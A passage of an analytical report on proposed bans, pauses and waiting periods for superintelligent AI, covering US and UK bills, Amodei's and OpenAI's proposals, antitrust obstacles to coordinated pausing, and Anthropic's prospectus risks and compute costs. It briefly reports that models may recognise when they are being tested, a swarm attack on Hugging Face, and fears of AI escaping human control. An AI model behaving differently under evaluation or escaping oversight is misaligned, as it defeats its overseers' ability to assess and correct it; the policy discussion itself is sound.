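If "human" means the best specialist in each field, current models probably fall short. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, so by his account it does not match the best AI researchers at their whole job. The clause about easy modification makes even that conclusion less certain, because engineers can give an existing model a web browser, a longer memory or a team of copies, and nobody can say in advance how much more it will then be able to do.

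The release of 23 September is narrower, because it requires AI to exceed people across most domains, not just match them. Sanders's post announcing the bill used a still narrower description, "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which by the developers' own accounts would exclude everything on sale. Judges would apply the text of the act, not his post. The sponsors could remove much of the doubt by specifying which people AI must exceed and in how many fields. That would not settle Reason magazine's separate complaint about the bill's "precursor" traits.

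### The British bill: forbidding the steps on the way

The British bill puts more effort into regulating what leads to superintelligence. It distinguishes three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, starting with compute. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much and, if they know, for what purpose.
- Skills, starting with four: hacking, manipulating people into causing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for example by filtering training data.
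- Accelerants, starting with automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally worked on this would face the same penalties as somebody building superintelligence.

A developer could commit the main offence on purpose or through recklessness. Courts would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills. That presumption would apply to almost any new frontier model, since each generation tends to be better at hacking than the last. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had not properly considered the risk or had acted unreasonably. Good intentions and compliance with voluntary safety codes would be no defence to a charge of building superintelligence on purpose.

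The ban on automated research applies only if an AI system sets or influences the aims or methods of the research without a person's approval before each important stage. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could therefore keep using AI for research if its staff approved each of these stages. The approval rule would help only if staff understood what they were approving, which becomes harder as the AI does more of the work. A company could also move the work abroad, because the bill does not punish activity wholly outside the United Kingdom.

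The British definition of superintelligence is narrower than the American one in most respects, but it might cover a specialised hacking system with no general intelligence if the system evaded the police and seriously damaged national security.

The inspection powers are unusually strong. Inspectors could test a model without letting its developer watch or keep the results, which would make it harder to train the model to pass. If one of the four skills approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a halt of up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. The Home Secretary could renew the halt after explaining the reasons to Parliament. But the bill has little chance of passing without the government's support.

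### Dignity, consent and the polls

Safety is the main argument for both bills, but some supporters would want a ban even if a superintelligence obeyed every instruction. They believe that people should run their own affairs, and that a machine that did everything better would make them dependent on it, even if it treated them well. When Prince Harry signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that AI poses new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour, though he did not call for a ban in that speech.

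One objection is that people can be outperformed without losing their dignity. Chess players have lost to computers since the 1990s and still enjoy the game. But they still govern themselves, and the worry is that a superintelligence would govern people. A better objection is that illness and poverty also take away people's control over their lives, so someone who cares about dignity has to weigh the illness and poverty a superintelligence might cure against the control it might take.

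Sanders argues from consent when he says that people throughout the world, rather than a few companies, must determine the future of humanity. AI differs from electricity and the internet, which nobody voted on either, because a town could refuse a power line but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. The argument from consent supports a moratorium, since the public might one day agree to the technology, whereas the argument from dignity supports a ban with no end date because no safety test would address it.

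Polls suggest that the public has not agreed so far:

- FLI's figure of 64%, mentioned earlier, comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It combines people who thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who thought they should never build it.
- YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025. It found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.
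- Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Given a choice, 80% preferred rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

Campaign groups paid for the first two polls. All three polls predate the incidents of 2026, which probably strengthened support for a ban. None measured how many people would still want a ban if it meant missing out on a better doctor or giving China the lead. The polls are good evidence that most people want more caution than they are getting, but weaker evidence that they would support any particular law.

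### From the July letter to five principles

Many employees of AI companies called for the ability to slow down development before their employers did. Their letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures, including some from every American frontier developer, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. The letter asked only for the tools to slow down, so people could sign it whether they wanted an immediate slowdown or only the option of one later.

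Amodei used the letter's phrase for his plan of 12 September. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon followed.

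Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, but insisted that this did not mean stopping. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he added that earlier safety policies focused too much on finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

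In his November essay, Amodei turned his plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start to train it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
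2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

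States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. The fifth principle could have the largest effect. It could amount to a moratorium if regulators chose low levels of capability, though high levels might hardly affect companies.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the first three principles would bind anyone who wanted to get round them. He expects that any developer could write a risk assessment that satisfies the rules but reveals little. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

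Nathan Sheffield and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, but less so for the fourth, because a fixed wait does not require anyone to decide whether a model is safe.

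### How much a waiting period delays

Amodei's fourth principle is aimed at what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people taking part or understanding what happens. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this delay almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will take AI beyond human control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's rule would then postpone the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

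Even that is too generous, as he suspects, because Anthropic can continue its research with older models during the wait. It loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the older ones do, a wait of w days delays progress by:

w × (1 − 1/g)

The table adds this up over six generations.

| Wait for each new model | All progress stops | New model would double research speed | New model would add 20% |
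|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If that compares AI help with none, one new generation probably speeds up research by much less than a factor of two, and the last column is the most realistic for now. The delay grows as new models speed up research more, so the rule would have its largest effect in the situation it is meant for. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by 81 days.

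Developers could weaken the rule by improving their models in many steps, each too small to count as a significant advance. They could also label research as safety work, which is exempt. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January and used the time to better protect its weights and improve alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to this work, many from the teams that train its models, and plans to move more than 100 others. According to Global News, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

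Outsiders cannot check when pretraining would otherwise have begun, as TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. On 26 October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month", listing it as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. TechTrenches nevertheless believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The transfer of staff is perhaps better evidence than the dates that Anthropic gave something up, since people fixing security problems can't also be making the next model more capable. Outsiders could have more confidence in a later delay if METR, which began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October, saw the schedule beforehand and reported any change.

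### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third.

Only the first reason concerns other countries, and it applies mainly to a halt that China does not join. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is large enough to manage that danger, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to such a pause itself or only doubts that it is possible. His September essay answers only part of the question. In it, he ranked a broad slowdown or temporary halt as the hardest international agreement to reach, and unlikely soon because states could cheat.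 He thought it would be easier to agree on a ban on clearly dangerous uses, shared tests before release and a limit on self-improvement.

The benefits are a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but they do not rule out a short pause. Based on the earlier estimate of lives lost to delay, cutting the risk of catastrophe by somewhat less than one percentage point would be enough to justify a year's wait, even for people who care only about those now alive. Amodei himself says one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

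Amodei's argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which he defends least. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how he would find out that it could not. A promise to stop if confidence is lost depends on the judgement of people with strong incentives to stay confident, some of them financial now that Anthropic is a public company.

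Häggström rejects the idea that Anthropic may wait for others before stopping. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports a proposal its advocates call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Amodei would answer that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would lead. Häggström's principle holds only if stopping delays the disaster, which depends on whether rivals would slow down, carry on, or hire Anthropic's staff and speed up.

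"Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar, a sponsor of the American bill, wrote in response on the day the essay came out. He and Amodei both want a law that can block dangerous models, but they disagree mainly about whether it should allow superintelligence at all.

### OpenAI's moving limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because a system far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if it was perfectly aligned. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

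They would set the limits mainly by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a one-in-four chance every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a set value. Pachocki would keep the first limit in place until people could better understand and monitor AI, for instance through a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity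 Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it also reflects better training methods. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements such as step-by-step reasoning (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't examine. Reinforcement learning can make a model a far better hacker without making it any better at predicting text, so a developer could keep to the limit and still build a much more dangerous agent.

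Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They rely on standards shared between developers, whereas Amodei wants a regulator that can block a model. Relying on shared standards creates a legal problem as well as a practical one.

### When slowing down together breaks the law

US competition law, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements between rivals to compete less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back stronger models for 90 days, customers would have to wait for better products, and prosecutors might treat the companies as a cartel limiting its output. Courts can fine a company $100 million or more and imprison executives for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

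Safety is not an easy defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. There is also good reason to be suspicious of a pact to slow down AI, because it could protect the leaders' profits, and companies would describe it as responsible whether or not it did. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, which had spared each of them the expense of keeping up with the others.

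Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett examined the problem in "Coordinated Pausing" (2023). In their scheme, developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the work in question and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then analyse the danger and add safeguards, and resume only once they meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ a good deal in legal risk:

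- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This is the safest version for the companies as long as they have no understanding between them.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together. This is the most exposed to a charge of collusion.
- One auditor tests everybody's models, and developers agree to pause if any model fails. The auditor makes the scheme look more neutral, but it is still an agreement between competitors.
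- The law requires the tests and the pauses. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named competition law as one of the main obstacles, and it remained one in late 2026. In July, Altman told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the difficulty was finding a way to slow down that did not look like collusion or shut out smaller rivals. Two months later, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, though he also urged companies to set standards together while they waited for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman replied that companies could begin to reassure the public without waiting for an exemption. That is true of steps each company takes alone, such as admitting auditors or publishing its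 perplexity figures, but it is much less clear for a limit that competitors agree not to cross, which OpenAI has asked members of Congress about.

Congress could pass an exemption, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it did not intend to challenge a particular plan. Companies may also jointly ask for a binding law. A waiting period that Congress imposed on everyone would avoid the problem, as would the American bill's ban and pause.

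### Ban, pause and waiting period compared

| | Ban on superintelligence | Pause on advanced AI | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | Sponsors of both bills | Sanders and Casar | Amodei |
| What stops | Building or deploying AI that meets the legal definition | Development of advanced models | Use of a much stronger new model to improve its successors |
| What continues | Less capable AI | Probably the use of existing models | Training, sales and safety research |
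| What ends it | A change in the law | A working department with rules for reviewing models | The passing of 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Hardest part to enforce | Deciding which systems meet the definition | Stopping the same work abroad | Seeing which model an engineer has used |
| Does it answer the dignity objection? | Yes | Only while it lasts | No |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not law in either country | Not law | Anthropic alone, for 14 days |

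## How developers try to avoid a ban and plan for one

AI companies have spent more than two years trying to influence the content of laws on frontier models and which governments could pass them. They also have to plan for the possibility that these efforts fail. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, describes in unusual detail how the company sees that risk.

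### California's safety bill

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill that could have kept a frontier model off the market because it might cause a catastrophe. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

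OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Meta was especially worried about the bill's effect on models that anyone can download, because their developer cannot control what others do with them. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company, xAI.

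The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. Lobbying may have contributed to the veto, but Newsom had also heard objections from academics and senior members of his own party. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not let officials block a model's release, so it is much less likely to delay one than SB 1047 would have been.

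### The attempt to override the states

A company that does business in every state would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the provision. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, arguing that ten years is a very long time in AI, and asked for a federal transparency law instead.

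On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to it, as had online child-safety groups. Another attempt at preemption failed in Congress that autumn, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply while they waited for the courts or Congress to act.

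The 2025 provision contained no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would have blocked. Anthropic later tried to combine federal rules with a block on state ones in a draft bill for Congress, which leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a similar bill, and weaker in others. He doubts that passing it would have been better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought that some of its wording was meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous models, and that the draft would also make it very hard for the federal government to block one. In reply, Amodei listed decisions that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos. The principles he published on 30 November would let states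 go further than federal law in most areas, which partly meets Calvin's objection.

### Campaign funds and the White House accord

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework instead of a "patchwork" of state laws. Meta set up its own funds to support state politicians who favour the industry. In February 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

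The elections of 3 November went badly for opponents of regulation. AI arguably helped bring about a Democratic "tsunami" sceptical of data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Texas elected a governor who had promised a moratorium, and voters chose tighter control in nearly every local measure on data centres. The funds' money, more than $100 million, did not keep AI from becoming a liability for politicians who had courted the industry. These results do not show how well the funds did in the races they entered, and even a list of their wins and losses would be weak evidence of their influence, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway.

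On 29 September 2026, between the launch of those funds and the vote, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

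Those duties concern how a company supervises itself, and it could meet all of them while training its next model at full speed. Outside audits might still produce records that a regulator could use later, but they might also persuade Congress that it doesn't need to legislate. Not all the signatories saw the accord as a substitute for law, since Amodei asked for binding rules two months later.

### What the companies want, and why

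The letters, donations and draft bills show what each company asked for, but its reasons are harder to establish. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to Trump, accuses Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect it from competitors, according to Dnews' *Συναγερμός ασφαλείας από την Anthropic*. He expects such rules to lead to a ban on openly available models, which are cheaper. Others suspect that Anthropic's warnings are advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Dnews that many people at Anthropic are "genuine idealists" who work alongside the usual marketing staff and lawyers.

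Some of the evidence fits Sacks's charge, since Anthropic could afford audits and waiting periods more easily than a smaller rival could. But Amodei's five principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most small developers and fall most heavily on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic itself. A company can also profit from a rule it sincerely thinks necessary, as DuPont did from the limits on CFCs.

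Anthropic's pledge to pause can be read in the same two ways. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the pledge in 2023. Its valuation was $380 billion when it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic may have changed course because keeping the promise had become far more expensive. The reasons it gave may also explain the change. It said that its rivals would not stop and that its scientists could not measure the threshold.

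### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Lawyers include many remote possibilities in such lists to protect a company from lawsuits, so a warning there is not a forecast. Several of the warnings nevertheless describe how a halt could affect Anthropic's finances.

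The first concerns delays that the company chooses. Anthropic tells investors that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also admits its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safeguards. Anthropic says it must regularly judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will judge correctly, according to NDTV Profit.

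Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models had caused no harm, Boston 25 News reports. After the summer of 2026, that possibility was not remote. This risk gives each developer a commercial reason to care about its rivals' safety, since a ban that followed an OpenAI accident would also cover Anthropic's Claude.

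Anthropic warns that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That warning is about liability for damage. Money lost while a law kept a product off the market would be a separate claim, and insurers would find it hard to price because the event depends on what politicians decide.

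The last warning is that much of Anthropic's spending on infrastructure is fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they use. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, add that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time. According to Mills, if Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements too, and then have to repay debts early or lose access to chips.

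### How much compute Anthropic has to pay for

Press reports of the total range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, because they count different things and appeared at different times.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | October prospectus | Agreements with providers of chips and servers |
| $518 billion | September draft | Spending expected over ten years with six partners |
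| Up to $807 billion | Press tallies of the October contracts | Firm and possible spending added together |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases |

The lowest figure is correct as a minimum, but reports disagree about the dates it covers. Yeni Şafak describes contracts that Anthropic has signed since late 2025, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* gives the total as of 31 December 2025. Yeni Şafak's version is more likely, because some of the largest contracts, including one with Amazon, date from spring 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that Anthropic had blacked out its own total in October, so reporters had to add up the contracts themselves.

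The November figure, $895.4 billion, is the best one for judging the financial effect of a halt, because the company supplied it along with a timetable. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of it is due within twelve months. Anthropic could avoid some of the spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the September draft, says that about 80% of the spending in that draft was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the chips.

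Anthropic has enough money to cover next year's expenses. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November from its share sale and a group of corporate investors. Its operations roughly break even, having made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third.

The other figure often quoted from the prospectus is that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. Yeni Şafak, which reports it, says only "last quarter", which could mean the second or the third. The figure is plausible because Anthropic released at least five major models between April and September. It shows how fast customers move to the newest model, but not whether they would stop paying for Claude if nothing newer came out.

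### Three halts and what they would cost

A simple example shows how differently three kinds of halt would affect a company of Anthropic's size. These are the assumptions, and only the first and last come from its accounts:

- Revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter, the level of Anthropic's third quarter.
- It grows by 20% in any quarter with a new model and stays flat in any quarter without one. (Actual growth in the third quarter was 47%.)
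- The halt binds every developer in the world, so customers can't find a newer model elsewhere.
- When training stops, the company has one finished model that it may still release. After the halt it needs three months to train the next.
- A new model would make research 20% faster than the model before it. By the formula given earlier for waiting periods, a 90-day wait then delays each new model by 15 days and a 60-day wait by 10 days. These delays add up.
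- The company has to pay $69.8 billion for compute during the year, whatever it sells.

| Revenue in billions of dollars | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year | Share needed for compute payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 20.4 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 109.5 | 64% |
| Six-month ban on new releases, then normal growth | 17.0 | 17.0 | 20.4 | 24.5 | 78.9 | 88% |
| The same ban, but stored models make up the lost ground | 17.0 | 17.0 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 98.6 | 71% |
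| Six-month halt to training, old models on sale | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 24.5 | 85.7 | 81% |
| 90-day wait before use in research | 20.4 | 23.8 | 27.8 | 32.3 | 104.3 | 67% |
| 60-day wait before use in research | 20.4 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 106.0 | 66% |

A ban on releases costs a company money immediately, but the company can keep training models and sell them when the ban ends. Its loss for the year could range from $11 billion to $31 billion, depending on how much the stored models help it recover. A halt to training costs little in the first months but more later, when the next model arrives late. A company confident of catching up would therefore prefer a ban on releases, though such a ban does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

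The halt to training also frees chips to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion of it on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.80. If Anthropic had switched a tenth of the $5.93 billion to serving customers and earned the same return, it would have taken in another $4 billion. That return is optimistic for additional sales, and prices would fall if every developer did the same. But Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it would be able to sell some of the extra capacity.

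The waiting period is by far the least burdensome of the three. The burden would grow if new models became much better at research. Anthropic might find even a short wait hard to accept if rivals abroad did not have to wait too. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

The 80% figure matters most when the halt binds only one company. If customers moved 25% of the revenue from its newer models to rivals in the first quarter and 50% in the second, its sales would fall to $13.6 billion and then $10.2 billion. That is $23.8 billion over six months, compared with $34 billion if every company had stopped. A government could do more damage by withdrawing recent models from sale. If it withdrew every model under six months old and customers were unwilling to go back to older ones,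 revenue would drop to $3.4 billion a quarter.

The result also depends on which count of the commitments is right. If only the $417 billion were binding, and it fell due at the same pace as the larger total, the year's payments would be about $33 billion, or 41% of revenue under the harsher version of the release ban instead of 88%.

On either count, Anthropic has enough cash to survive six months. A halt of several years would be harder to survive. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a Barron's article, puts the commitments at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its level of late 2026, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, which would also have to cover salaries and other bills.

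### How investors reacted

Investors have seen only short delays, and each came when other things were moving prices. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for slower progress in an essay on 12 September, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The essay only proposed a slowdown, and it may not have caused the fall, because interest rates were rising and investors had begun to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company explained that its call for a slower pace applied only to future models able to automate AI research completely.

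Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion in early October to about $1.5 trillion later that month. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that the drop followed a meeting where the company gave investors details of its finances. Growth had slowed, and AI prices were falling across the industry. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reported that the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4% on 5 November and that some investors began to talk of a $1.1 trillion valuation.

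By then Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it was delaying its next model by more than a month. Buyers still paid $83 a share on 18 November, above the range the company had proposed, and the price ended the first day of trading 17% higher. A delay of that length therefore did not prevent the largest share sale on record, although this does not show that investors approved of the delay or even gave it much thought. Similarly, OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and was reportedly still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Its revenue was growing fast in the meantime.

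None of these cases tests how shareholders would react to an indefinite halt. Shareholders who opposed one at Anthropic could not vote its leaders out, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote. The share protects the leaders' decision from investors whether they stop or carry on, but it does not bind lenders or suppliers, who can still demand their money.

### Which preparations would help

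Revenue from existing models is the best protection against a halt to training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees. But an old model loses value when others catch up. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch AI research that found openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If an American halt lasted six months and Chinese developers ignored it, customers could download a model as good as Claude before the halt ended. A company that relies on old models therefore has a strong interest in other countries joining any halt.

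Flexible contracts help too, but Anthropic has few of them. Its agreement with SpaceX should cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and from 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. If it gave notice on the first day of a six-month halt, it would save about $9.3 billion but lose chips that it might badly need when every developer started training again. Anthropic can leave its agreement with Microsoft only if Microsoft seriously breaks it, so it would probably have to keep paying during a ban. A clause that suspended payments while the law forbade training would be more useful than a right to cancel, though suppliers would surely charge for it.

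Staged releases, in which a few approved customers get a model first, are useful when a halt is imposed because of misuse. In June 2026 the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos to some organisations four days before everyone else. A developer that already knows who its customers are can do this more quickly. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's checks on customers vary with the channel they buy through, so it could prepare better here. Staged release would not help under the bill by Sanders and Casar, which also forbids internal use.

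Evidence of safety can shorten a moratorium that ends once a condition is met. Anthropic has begun to build a record of such evidence. It gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff for a report published on 5 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The exercise is more credible because METR found that development had sped up, an inconvenient result two weeks before a share sale. However, Anthropic removed much of the report before publication, partly to keep commercial secrets, and one of its founders accepted that this makes the work harder to check.

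Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that models may realise when they are being tested, which makes their safety much harder to assess, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company calls safety work "resource-intensive" with uncertain returns, and in a sample week in July it used about 6% of its research computing on safety. Research into whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is watching would probably do more to satisfy a regulator than more test scores.

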